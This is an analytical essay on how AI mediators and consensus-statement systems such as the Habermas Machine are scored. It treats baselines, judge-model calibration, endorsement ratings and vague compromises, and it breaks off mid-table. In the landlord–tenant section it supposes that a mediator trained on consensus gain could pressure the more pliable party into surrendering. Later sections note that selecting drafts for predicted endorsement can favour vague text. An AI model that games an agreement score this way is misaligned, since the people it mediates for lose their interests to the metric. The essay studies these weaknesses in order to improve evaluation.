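When Yun and colleagues told the parties to be accommodating, which means putting the other side's interests first, the mediators' gains fell by 14 to 67 points. The researchers take this as evidence that one-sided conflicts demand a special skill. But accommodating parties probably agree on most things without help, so the drop may instead reflect how little a mediator can add, which also makes any slip look large. Publishing the scores with and without a mediator, as well as the gain, would help readers tell these explanations apart.

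### Two simulations with other baselines

ProMediate, the 2025 test by Liu and colleagues, mainly scores how much agreement rises between the first ten turns of a conversation and the last ten. Parties can reach more agreement without a mediator, and the test includes runs without one, but the score doesn't subtract the rise in those runs. The table compares runs with and without a mediator, using the more sophisticated of the test's two AI mediators. Each figure averages 30 conversations.

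| How the parties behave | Rise without a mediator | Rise with the AI mediator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 points | 22.6 points | +3.9 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 points | 13.3 points | −4.2 |
| No instructions | 11.4 points | 11.4 points | 0.0 |
| Competing | 6.8 points | 10.7 points | +3.8 |

The mediator added less than one point on average across the four rows. The summary at the start of the paper makes the mediator look better, because it reports only the competing parties and compares the mediator with a simpler AI mediator that did barely better than none. The table also shows that accommodating parties with no mediator made more progress than competing parties with the best mediator, so scores from different tests aren't comparable.

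*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher agreement rate. In simulations of 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court, every party accepted the mediator's proposal in 82% of cases. The researchers ran no simulations without a mediator, so we can't tell how much of that rate was due to mediation. If the parties would have agreed in 75% of the disputes on their own, the mediator added 7 of a possible 25 percentage points, a gain of 28%. If they would never have agreed on their own, the gain is 82%.

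Yun and colleagues contrast their low scores with resolution rates of 80% to 90% in earlier work, including this study, and attribute the gap to their harder and more varied disputes. That is probably part of the reason, but some of the gap would remain even if the disputes were identical, because a resolution rate and a consensus gain measure different things.

The behaviour of the simulated parties affects the resolution rate at least as much as the mediator does. When Chen and colleagues kept the same mediator but told all the parties to compete, success fell from 82% to 11%. When they told everyone to compromise instead, it rose to 99%. A high score from a simulation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how stubborn the parties were.

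### Judged by whom?

In a court, a case has settled when the parties sign an agreement, whether or not they keep to it. Other programmes have used looser tests. The Neighborhood Justice Centers counted a dispute as resolved before a hearing if either party told them it was over. They counted more than a third of their successes this way.

In the SoCRATES benchmark, a judge model rates the parties' agreement from 1 to 5. To check its ratings, two graduate students rated 1,844 excerpts from the conversations on the same scale. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the students', where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. For the final excerpt of each conversation, which matters most for consensus gain, the correlation was 0.80. On those final excerpts, it was 0.53 for online workers and 0.43 for a judge that followed ProMediate's method. Yun and colleagues call the students experts.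 The students were not professional negotiators, but a researcher with academic training in negotiation supervised them.

A high correlation means that the judge and the students tend to put conversations in the same order, but the judge's scores may still be too high or too low overall. A judge that rated everything one point too high would have the same correlation, but a true rise from 0.40 to 0.60 would become a rise from 0.65 to 0.85, and the consensus gain would increase from 33 to 57. Reporting the average difference between the judge's ratings and the students' would reveal this error.

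One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the parties, judged the conversations and competed as one of the eight mediators. It came third, so there is no sign that it favoured itself. With a different judge model, the average gain across all mediators rose only from 25.9 to 26.5, and the ranking stayed broadly similar. Changing the model that played the parties shifted the scores but largely preserved the pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The ranking of the mediators is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 34.4.

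Transcripts seem to give an outside reader decent evidence of whether people agreed but poor evidence of whether they were happy about it. Chen and colleagues compared their judge model with legal experts using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Kappa was 0.67 for the risk that the dispute would end in court, 0.52 for consensus and 0.36 for the parties' satisfaction. On satisfaction, the experts agreed with one another no better than they agreed with the model.

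### On which issues, and on whose terms?

Most disputes involve several issues, and some matter much more to one side than to the other. In the SoCRATES disputes, each party has 100 points, divided among the issues by how much it cares about each. The simulated parties see their own points and bargain accordingly. But the points aren't used to calculate the score, which is a plain average of the agreement ratings.

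Suppose a landlord and a tenant disagree about unpaid rent, repairs, and whether the tenant can stay. The tenant gives these issues 20, 50 and 30 points, and the landlord gives them 60, 25 and 15. Without a mediator, they stall halfway on each issue, with ratings of 3 and an overall score of 0.50. The table compares three ways a mediated conversation might end. It assumes that whoever wins an issue gets all the points they gave it.

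| Outcome | Agreement ratings | Consensus gain | Tenant's points | Landlord's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant gives way on everything | 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The landlord gets the rent, and the tenant gets the repairs and stays | 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| The landlord gets the rent and the tenant stays, but they leave the repairs open | 5, 3, 5 | 67 | 30 | 60 |

The tenant's surrender gets the same perfect score as a sensible trade, and a higher score than a partial deal that leaves her better off. The score would be the same if the mediator had pressured her into surrendering. A mediator trained on consensus gain would get no more reward for finding the trade than for getting one party to surrender. It would often be easier to work out which party is more likely to give way and pressure them.

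Chen and colleagues found signs of this problem in their simulation. When all the parties were accommodating, the success rate rose from 82% to 97%, but satisfaction fell from 54.8 to 53.4 out of 100. The researchers call this "Surface-level Consensus", in which people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. The drop is small, but a reader who saw only the success rate would have expected a clear improvement.

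Yun and colleagues could fix much of this without running new conversations. Their judge already records which option each party supports at each stage. They also have each party's points for whole issues, but they would have to decide how many points each option is worth to each side. They could then report what each party got alongside the consensus gain, which would make it easy to spot a mediator who kept winning agreement at one side's expense.

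### Can a mediator get credit for an impasse?

Sometimes the right result is no deal. Suppose a worker expects to come away from a trial with $35,000 after costs, and her employer won't pay more than $20,000. A good mediator would help her see that she should go to court, while a bad one might talk her into accepting the $20,000.

None of the three simulations would reward the good mediator. In the SoCRATES benchmark, parties can score well for issues they settled before walking away, but they get no credit for turning down a bad offer. Chen and colleagues would penalise the mediator twice, because they count the case as a failure and treat a higher risk of litigation as a worse outcome.

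Liu and colleagues come closest to giving mediators credit when the parties don't agree. They noticed that agreement often fell just after a good intervention, and suggest that parties sometimes have to state their differences before they can resolve them. They also used a judge model to rate separately how well the mediator handled misunderstanding, anger, poor reasoning and breakdowns in communication. Those ratings had almost no correlation with the effect on agreement, so a mediator can be rated highly even if the parties remain divided. But the ratings don't assess whether ending the talks was the right decision.

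The SoCRATES filter could make agreement rates harder to interpret. A dispute that goes unresolved three times may need a better mediator, or it may have no solution that both sides should accept. Yun and colleagues designed the disputes to be resolvable, but they don't report checking that each one has a deal that beats both parties' fallback options. If a dispute has no such deal, a mediator who leaves it unresolved still gets a lower agreement rate.

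Researchers could turn this into a test by including some disputes that shouldn't settle. The SoCRATES parties already have fallback plans in their private instructions, so researchers would mainly need to value those plans in the same points as the issues. A mediator would then pass if the talks ended without a deal and fail if it persuaded someone to accept less than their fallback. A system that had merely learned to push for agreement would do badly on these disputes, even if its average gain on the others was high.

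Even with that addition, the score would cover only part of a mediator's work. Yun and colleagues say they focused on consensus because it is closely tied to settlement and they could score it consistently. They say this leaves out, among other things, the parties' satisfaction, procedural fairness, the restoration of trust and emotional repair, which are harder to validate because they depend on how the parties see them. Better judge models won't fully solve that problem while the parties are simulated, since a simulated party's report of feeling respected is weak evidence that a person would have felt the same.

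## How to read an endorsement score

Asking real people whether they endorse a statement avoids relying on simulated participants, but their answers still need careful reading. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues tested on adults in the UK. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in a comparison involving 439 people. The abstract on Google DeepMind's page reports this preference in the same sentence as the total of 5,734 participants, which makes the result easy to overstate. The others took part in different experiments or helped to produce the training data.

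### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

A group usually has five members, who discuss three questions in about an hour without ever talking to each other. A typical question is whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. The machine writes several group statements. Each person rates how far they agree with each one and how good its argument is, then ranks them.
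3. The statement that does best in the group's rankings goes back to everyone, and each person writes a private critique of it.
4. The machine writes revised statements using the opinions, the critiques and the earlier winner. The group rates and ranks these too.
5. Each person chooses between the original winner and the revised winner, then answers a short survey about whether their view has changed.

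The machine runs a simulated election to choose which statement the group sees. One language model generates 16 candidates, and the personalised reward model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank all 16. The machine combines these rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other one head to head wins. The rule also stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which matters because a language model may generate much the same statement several times.

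The winner of this election may not have the highest average rating. Suppose three members would give statement A 7 out of 7 and statement B 6, while the other two would give A 1 and B 5. A wins by three votes to two, although its average is 4.6 and B's is 5.6. In their later essay, Tessler and colleagues defend rankings on the grounds that the strength of preferences is hard to compare between people and that averaging rewards people who exaggerate. They also point out that the election is only as fair as the predictions it uses. If the reward model wrongly predicts the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, for example, the votes counted for them will be wrong.

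### How the researchers trained it

Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. To train them, the researchers ran repeated rounds of group discussions, in which 2,473 people in 578 groups considered 1,630 questions. The model that writes statements learned from those that participants had rated as high quality. The reward model learned from participants' rankings, which the researchers split into pairs. It gives each statement a score for each person, and the difference between two scores predicts which statement that person will prefer:

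**Chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is 73%.

When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to high endorsement. They also found some evidence that their small, specially trained model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model given only instructions. Both models are now old, so that result may not hold for current ones.

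The machine had an advantage in the later tests because it was trained on thousands of ratings by people much like those who would judge it. This training favours whatever wording such people tend to endorse. The researchers did hold back 12 topics from training to check that the machine could also handle unfamiliar ones.

### The comparison with human mediators

For this experiment, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random as the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and paid them a bonus each time the group preferred their statement, which could raise their basic pay by about half. The mediators were therefore motivated amateurs. In each of four rounds, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and there was no critique round.

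Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44% of the time. A statistical model of the same choices estimated the probability of preferring the machine at 57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 53.5% to 61.4%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The machine's statements also received higher endorsement ratings than the human ones, with an odds ratio of 1.36. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were therefore 36% higher for the machine. If 50% of the ratings for a human statement were "agree" or better, about 58% would be for the machine's. If the human figure were 80%, the machine's would be about 84%. The odds ratio for argument quality was 1.54.

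These numbers support the fairly narrow claim that people in the UK somewhat preferred the machine's first drafts to first drafts by paid amateurs. They don't show how the machine would compare with a professional, who could normally also ask the parties questions.

An average for human writers can also hide large differences in skill. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes a test of an AI that writes Community Notes on X. Raters found 13% of its notes helpful enough for X to display, compared with 18% of notes by humans. Yet the AI had a higher rate than 85% of the human writers, presumably because a minority of good and prolific writers raised the human average. The scoring also penalised notes with few ratings, which hurt the AI because it submitted its notes later. R Street's count, which covered other notes, favoured the AI. Separate results for each of the 75 human mediators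 would show whether the Habermas Machine beat most of them by a little or lost to the best of them.

Length could also explain the machine's lead. Its statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the mediators', even though the researchers had encouraged the mediators to write more, and length affected all the ratings. The machine kept its lead after the researchers adjusted for length. But a longer statement can include more people's concerns as well as more padding, and a statistical adjustment can't easily separate the two, so giving the machine and the mediators the same word limit would be a cleaner test.

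The researchers also asked 155 outside raters to judge the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more logical than the mediators', better at capturing the majority view, and less likely to reflect only the writer's opinion. Their ratings of the machine's and mediators' statements did not differ significantly on whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

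In the paper's one-page summary, the researchers write that external judges gave the machine higher ratings for "perceived fairness", but the detailed results don't show that its summaries were fairer. The researchers also write in the abstract that participants rated the statements as more informative, clear and unbiased, although in the full paper these ratings come from the external judges. The detailed results are the better source for anyone citing the study as evidence of fairness.

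### What the critique round added

The evidence that critiques help is stronger. In three more sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement over the original in 64% to 68% of cases. This is a much larger margin than the machine had over human mediators.

People might prefer a revised statement just because they have worked on it. To test this, the researchers ran 50 more groups in which everyone wrote critiques, but only some of the new statements incorporated them. Participants still ranked the statements that incorporated critiques higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Since everyone had made the same effort, the content of the critiques must have made a difference.

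*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* reports that human feedback also improved the Community Notes that Grok, a language model, drafts and revises on X. Human mediators might benefit just as much from critiques, but they had no chance to use any in the Habermas Machine experiments.

### How to calculate group agreement

Endorsing a statement is different from agreeing about the underlying issue. To measure the latter, the researchers asked participants before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". They then calculated a group agreement index:

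**Group agreement = the difference between the percentage who agree and the percentage who disagree**

| Group of five | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 on one side | 100 − 0 | 100 |
| 4 against 1 | 80 − 20 | 60 |
| 3 against 1, with 1 neutral | 60 − 20 | 40 |
| 3 against 2 | 60 − 40 | 20 |
| 2 against 2, with 1 neutral | 40 − 40 | 0 |

After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average (8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main sets of groups). The index rises by 40 points when one person moves from the smaller side to the larger one, so a rise of eight points is equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five discussions.

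The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first set, an increase of about 16 percentage points, and the other two sets showed similar shifts. Reporting only the final 38.6% would overstate the machine's effect, because many of those groups had agreed from the start.

The index leaves out how strongly people feel and which side they are on. A group that goes from 4–1 in favour to 4–1 against scores 60 both times. A person who softens from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" doesn't affect the score either, although a mediator might consider that progress.

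Random changes of mind can also make the index misleading. If one person in a 3–2 group changes sides, the index either rises by 40 points (4–1) or stays the same (2–3). A comparison group is therefore essential, and the researchers separately recruited 372 people in 75 groups who read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statements. Their average index fell by half a point, so random changes and exposure to other opinions probably don't explain the rise.

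In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. They suggest that giving opinions privately and then receiving a shared statement may be what brings people together, whoever writes the statement.

How a study treats missing people can also change its unanimity figure. Tessler and colleagues counted only discussions in which all five members answered both before and after. That rule is clear, but it would make the results look better if unhappy members were more likely to leave. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, reports that among 100 groups of people solving a logic puzzle, the share that reached full consensus ranged from 24% to 57%, depending on how Shao defined participation and a final answer. About a fifth of the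 participants had never posted anything.

### Who moved towards whom?

Members disagreed at the start of about 77% of the main discussions. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, the initial minority grew in 20% to 26%, and neither side grew in at least 42%. Minorities therefore won people over fairly often, but opinion moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The text of the statements moved in the other direction. The researchers used a language model to turn each opinion and statement into a list of numbers, then calculated where it fell on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the critiques. The measure is only approximate, since the position of people's written opinions on that line accounted for about 41% of the variation in how they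 rated the issue.

Someone in the minority may rate a statement highly because the statement moved closer to their view, or because they moved closer to the majority's. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by reporting endorsement separately for people who began in the minority, along with how much those people's positions changed.

The closest thing to a replication is a virtual citizens' assembly that the same team ran in April and May 2023 with 200 people representative of the UK population. The participants used the machine to discuss nine questions over three weekly sessions, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally includes. They endorsed the statements about as strongly as the earlier participants had, and their groups also moved closer together.

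Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also see whether opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. There was weaker evidence of shifts on three other questions, about national pride, the minimum wage and net zero.

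The researchers found no sign that groups changed their views because the machine's statements favored one side. But a government using such a system to consult the public would want to know that it can shift opinion on asylum by 12 percentage points, and endorsement ratings don't measure such shifts.

### Four meanings of a high rating

Suppose four people each give 6 out of 7 to a statement that the voting age should stay at 18. Priya agrees with it. Tom would lower the age to 16 but admires the argument. Ana also disagrees but thinks the statement treats her side fairly. Lee has stopped reading closely because he wants to leave. Their average is 6, as it would be if all four agreed with the statement.

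Separate questions can distinguish these meanings:

| What the person means | Question that isolates it | Who answered it in the Habermas Machine study |
|---|---|---|
| I agree | Do you personally agree with this statement? | Group members |
| It is well written | How good is the argument, whatever your own opinion? | Group members |
| It is fair to all of us | Is this a fair summary of everyone's opinions? | Outside raters only |
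| I want to finish | Would you accept this version now, or spend ten more minutes improving it? | Nobody |

Even a direct question about agreement won't measure agreement perfectly, since Tom, Ana and Lee may all answer generously. Evaluators can compare their answers with each person's position on the issue. If someone still wants to lower the voting age but strongly endorses a statement against it, the rating probably reflects something other than agreement. Tessler and colleagues collected both endorsement ratings and participants' positions and published their data, so other researchers could run this check.

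Good writing may have contributed to the machine's ratings. In the survey after each round, participants reported no change in their view 60.3% of the time, but chose the opinion they had originally written as the best expression of their view only 33.3% of the time. So at least 27% of the time, people hadn't changed their minds but thought the group statement expressed their view better than their own paragraph did. Helping people express their views is useful, especially when they had five minutes to write, but it is different from bringing opponents together.

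The question about fairness should go to the group members, especially those in the minority. Outside raters can compare a statement with the written opinions, but they may not know which omission would bother someone most. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) focuses on "losers' consent", the willingness of the losing side to accept a decision. In its experiment with 181 people, an AI interviewed some participants about their background and beliefs, and some explored a visual display of other people's views and experiences. The aim was for dissenters in particular to feel heard and respected, whether or not the group agreed.

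Evaluators can help determine whether people just want to finish by offering to pay them for the extra ten minutes. Those who decline are then more likely to be content with the statement than short of time. Evaluators can also slip in a statement that argues for the opposite conclusion. If someone gives both statements a 6, those scores probably aren't very informative about either one.

General questions about satisfaction are even harder to interpret. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* compares three AI models as facilitators of group discussions. Participants gave Haiku 4.5 a score of 3.1 for making the discussion productive and gave the other two models 4.1 and 4.2. Yet average satisfaction was 4.4 with Haiku and 4.3 with each of the others. People evidently enjoyed the discussion or liked the result without giving Haiku much credit.

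Some people also tend to give higher ratings than others. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), people who had used AI more, felt more positive about it, or tended to give socially desirable answers were more satisfied with every process they tried. A system tested on AI enthusiasts could therefore get a higher average than a better system tested on sceptics. Asking the same person to compare two statements largely removes this problem, because their tendency to rate high or low applies to both. This is one advantage of the 56% preference figure over a raw endorsement rating.

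### Does it matter that people know an AI wrote it?

Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm generated the group statements. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded in a letter to *Science*, which MINT Lab summarises in *Letter in Science (2025)*. They worry that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective, without understanding the choices behind it, such as how it combines rankings. In *Communications of the ACM*, Sætra asks whether people would judge the same statement differently if they thought a human had written it.

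Knowing that a machine wrote a statement could raise or lower participants' endorsement of it. Some might see a machine as neutral, while others might resent a machine that tells them what their group thinks. Researchers could find out by giving everyone the same statements and randomly telling half of them that a human mediator was the author. Any difference in ratings would come from the label. If the machine label raised endorsement, an organiser might still want to use the machine, but its score would no longer be evidence that it writes better statements.

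### Newer systems that ask people

Later researchers have mostly built related systems or reused the data, and few seem to have repeated the original experiment. Their scores often look similar, but they come from different people answering different questions.

The joint statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders come closest to real use. Konya and colleagues reported agreement for each side separately, with a minimum of 84%, which is much more informative than an overall average. If 70 of 100 participants came from one side and all of them agreed, the overall figure could reach 84% with the support of only 14 of the other 30. However, the study had no competing statements from human mediators, so the result doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

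*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a much larger test of AI summaries. For each of ten questions, 300 people in the US wrote their opinions, and five language models summarised samples of them. Another 4,500 people then wrote their own opinions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for policymakers to use. Rating these separately makes it clearer what a high score means than a single endorsement question does. But the raters weren't the people whose opinions had been summarised, so although they could judge whether a summary covered views like theirs, their ratings don't show whether the original group would have accepted it.

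The pluralistic agents study asked participants to compare whole processes for setting a budget. In one, they took part in the discussion themselves, in another a personal AI agent argued for them, and in a third a single AI served as the baseline. Participants preferred the first two to the single AI on every outcome. None of the processes was a discussion among several humans, and participants split evenly when asked to compare the agents with such a discussion.

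The study also revealed a problem with using preferences to score mediators. Some participants had a less cooperative agent, which tended to push harder for what they wanted. They preferred using agents to speaking for themselves more strongly than the average participant did. So people may favor an AI that pushes for what they want, even when that makes it harder for the group to agree.

A system with a different aim may need a different measure. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an AI that helps people examine their own views. It is instructed not to advocate a policy, praise the user's stance or try to make anyone less extreme. The researchers scored 391 groups on the quality of their discussion. A discussion could improve by that standard while the group remained as divided as before, and a useful system might then look like a failure if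 judged by its endorsement score.

### When a model predicts the endorsement

Some newer evaluations have a model estimate what participants would endorse instead of asking them. This is much cheaper and lets researchers test thousands of drafts. The estimates need checking against real participants' answers, preferably for the same kind of text.

*Agora* includes a partial check of this kind. Its researchers interviewed 90 people about the minimum wage and hiring, and a language model predicts how strongly each of them would support any policy a student drafts. The predictions matched the interviewees' actual votes 82% of the time on two starting policies, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Students then revised their drafts to raise the predicted support, with a $50 bonus for the most popular ones. The interviewees never voted on the revised drafts, so the predictions may not be as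 accurate for those drafts.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses opinions from the Habermas Machine's published data but replaces the original ratings with a calculation. For each group member, it measures how improbable a statement is under a language model that represents that person's opinion. The statement's score is the result for the worst-off member, so better results for the others can't make up for it. Evaluators could usefully copy this by reporting the lowest human rating in each group. But a person may still disagree with a statement that the model rates as probable.

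General-purpose language models don't predict these judgements very well. In the summary test with 4,500 raters, the correlation between their ratings and human ratings of the same summaries never exceeded 0.4. A smaller model trained on the human ratings reached about 0.48. It also ranked the five summary-writing models in the same order as humans did on informativeness (a correlation of 1.00), but was less accurate on how well the summaries represented people's views (0.60). The ranking correlations are rough because there were only five models to rank, but the weakest result was on the question closest to whether people would feel that a statement speaks for them.

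*Habermolt* (2026) takes delegation further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and coming back to a discussion take more time than many people have. People may still reject a statement that their representatives endorse. Shao's logic-puzzle study, which gave each AI agent one person's initial answer and let the agents discuss the puzzle in matched groups, gives a reason for caution. In two checks that allowed for differences in how people and agents participated, the AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by about 34 percentage points when the models ran in chat mode and about 44 points in reasoning mode. An organiser who uses AI representatives should therefore ask at least a random sample of the people they represent to rate the final statement.

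## Checking for vague compromises

People can strongly endorse a statement that doesn't settle the question they were discussing. The statement may be vague and leave the decision open, or it may be ambiguous, so that opponents can each read their own policy into it. A mediator aiming for high ratings has a reason to write both kinds of statement.

### Why specific clauses lose support

Suppose five residents discuss whether the council should close Mill Lane to cars, and a mediator drafts three sentences:

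1. Mill Lane should be safe and pleasant for everyone.
2. Its shops must be able to receive deliveries.
3. The council should close it to cars from 10am to 4pm.

Only the third sentence answers the question. The table shows how the residents might rate the draft out of 7, with and without that sentence.

| Resident | With the closure | Without the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Asha, who cycles | 7 | 6 |
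| Bill, who has small children | 7 | 6 |
| Carmen, who works from home | 5 | 6 |
| Dan, who drives to work | 3 | 6 |
| Ewa, who owns a shop | 2 | 5 |
| **Mean** | **4.8** | **5.8** |

Deleting the closure from the draft raises the mean rating by one point. Asha and Bill lose the part they wanted most, but their ratings barely fall because they still agree with the rest. Dan and Ewa no longer have their main reason to object. The shorter draft would also win a head-to-head vote by three to two, although the council would learn almost nothing from it.

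The effect depends on how much people tolerate empty text. If Asha and Bill resented the shorter draft and each rated it 3, its mean would be 4.6 and the closure would stay in. But people asked whether they agree with a statement usually have no reason to rate it lower for what it omits.

Larger groups make the problem worse. If each person has a one in five chance of objecting to a clause, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objects is 33% in a group of five but only about 1% in a group of 20. A mediator who wanted unanimous support from 20 people would have to drop nearly every such clause.

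### How choosing the best draft can lower quality

An AI mediator can write many drafts and keep the one with the highest predicted endorsement, as the Habermas Machine does with its reward model and simulated election. Whether this produces worse statements depends on how strongly people favor vague drafts and whether those drafts also tend to be poor. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

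Let Q be a draft's quality, meaning its usefulness to whoever has to act on it, and let V be its vagueness. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.6, so vaguer drafts tend to be worse. The endorsement score is Q + 2V, so people reward vagueness twice as much as quality.

If all these quantities follow a bell curve, the best-scoring of 32 drafts will be about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean score. Its expected quality depends on how closely quality moves with the score:

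**Expected change in quality = 2.07 × (covariance of Q and the score ÷ standard deviation of the score)**

1. The covariance of Q and the score is 1 + 2 × (−0.6) = −0.2. It is negative, so drafts with higher scores tend to be slightly worse.
2. The variance of the score is 1 + 4 + 2 × 2 × (−0.6) = 2.6, so its standard deviation is 1.61.
3. The expected change in quality is 2.07 × (−0.2 ÷ 1.61) = −0.26.

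The council would therefore do better with a draft picked at random. The same method gives the change in vagueness, and the table also includes two cases where people reward vagueness less.

| Score | Correlation of Q and V | Change in quality | Change in vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q + 2V | −0.6 | −0.26 | +1.80 |
| Q + V | −0.6 | +0.93 | +0.93 |
| Q + V | 0 | +1.46 | +1.46 |

In the last row, the covariance is 1 and the standard deviation of the score is 1.41, so quality and vagueness both rise by 2.07 × (1 ÷ 1.41) = 1.46. When the correlation between quality and vagueness is −0.6, selection lowers quality only if people weight vagueness more than 1.67 times as heavily as quality (1 ÷ 0.6). Above that weight, choosing from more drafts lowers quality further. In the first row, for example, the loss grows from 0.26 with 32 drafts to 0.40 with 1,000.

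To find out which row is closest to a real system, evaluators would need to keep the rejected drafts. Judges who don't know which draft won could rate all the drafts for usefulness and vagueness, and group members could rate a random sample for endorsement. A regression of endorsement on usefulness and vagueness would estimate their weights, and the judges' ratings would give the correlation between the two. Comparing each winner with a random draft from the same batch would be quicker. Vaguer, less useful winners would suggest the first row, and vaguer but more useful winners would suggest one of the other two.

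*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) made half of this comparison with the Habermas Machine's predecessor. It compared single drafts from a language model with drafts chosen from 16 by the same model for the highest predicted agreement. People agreed slightly more with the chosen drafts and rated their quality higher, which is evidence against the first row. But the same people gave both ratings, and the researchers warn that participants may have used quality as a proxy for agreement. The study didn't measure vagueness.

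### Does it help to protect the least satisfied person?

Many designers worry that averaging lets a majority ignore a minority, and propose giving more weight to whoever likes a statement least. This could reward vagueness even more than averaging does. Removing the closure from the Mill Lane draft raises its lowest rating from 2 to 5, three times the rise in the mean. Scoring a statement only by its lowest rating gives each member something close to a veto, and the easiest way to avoid a veto is to leave out anything a member might object to.

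Bakker and colleagues built a system that could follow rules across this whole range. It combines the members' predicted ratings using a formula with one adjustable number, α:

**Group score = (mean of each rating raised to the power 1 − α) raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 − α)**

When α is 0, this is the ordinary average. As α rises, low ratings count for more, and as it approaches infinity only the lowest rating counts. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the system uses the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n ratings. The table applies three of these rules to the Mill Lane ratings.

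| Rule | With the closure | Without the closure | Gain from deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 4.8 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Lowest rating (α = infinity) | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

When Bakker and colleagues tested the same three rules on people, the choice of rule made no reliable difference to either the average or the lowest rating. The only clear difference was that statements chosen for their predicted average received a higher lowest rating than statements chosen to maximise the lowest rating. The researchers suggest that choosing by the average had already raised the ratings of the least satisfied. Another possible reason is that the lowest of several predictions is often the one with the largest error, so a rule that relies on it may select statements based on prediction errors.

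This result means a vendor may truthfully describe its voting rule as protecting minorities even when the rule has no effect on what minorities think of the statements. For buyers of such a system, the lowest ratings that real people give are better evidence than the vendor's description. The experiment doesn't show whether any of the rules produced vaguer text, because nobody scored the statements for vagueness.

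*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* explains how protecting the least satisfied person can produce hedging. Its system builds a statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If no next token suits everyone, a system that looks only one token ahead may choose an uninformative one that avoids commitment. A system that looks several tokens ahead can find a sentence that starts controversially but ends with a qualification that opponents accept. For example, Ewa might object to "The council should close Mill Lane" but accept it with "except to shop deliveries" added.

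Searching ahead (average score 4.18) and keeping several partial drafts going (2.87) both did better for the least satisfied member than choosing the best of four finished drafts (6.35), where lower is better. But text that a language model assigns high probability gets better scores, so part of the improvement could come from stock phrases.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* proposes guaranteeing minorities some influence, which calls for similar caution. A minority can use that influence to add a safeguard or to remove the decision altogether, so a designer should check which happens.

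### Are AI consensus statements vague?

The best evidence that the Habermas Machine's statements aren't vague compromises is that outside raters found them more informative than those of human mediators. If the machine had won endorsement mainly by leaving things out, its statements should have been rated less informative. However, the human mediators were amateurs who wrote shorter statements, and a statement can inform readers about everyone's concerns without settling anything. For example, the Mill Lane draft would still mention safety and deliveries after the closure was removed.

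Tessler and colleagues also found that 96% of the statements fell within the range of their group's opinions on the line from "disagree" to "agree", and took this as a sign of compromise. But a statement that avoids the question would probably land near the middle too, so falling within the range doesn't show that a statement is a compromise rather than an evasion.

Some of the results for the 2022 system raise a similar doubt. On questions that divided the group, about 66% of its statements were less divisive than a plain position such as "We should lower the speed limit". That may be because the system found terms that both sides liked, or because its statements, unlike the plain position, didn't commit people to anything.

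The most direct evidence of vagueness comes from *Habermolt*, the platform on which AI representatives deliberate for their users. Its researchers took ten deliberations and compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement for each. Two judge models scored how actionable each statement was:

| Score | What the statement contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | A pure principle |
| 2 | A direction without specifics |
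| 3 | A concrete plan with at least one important detail missing |
| 4 | A commitment that is ready to carry out and names who must act |
| 5 | A drafted policy |

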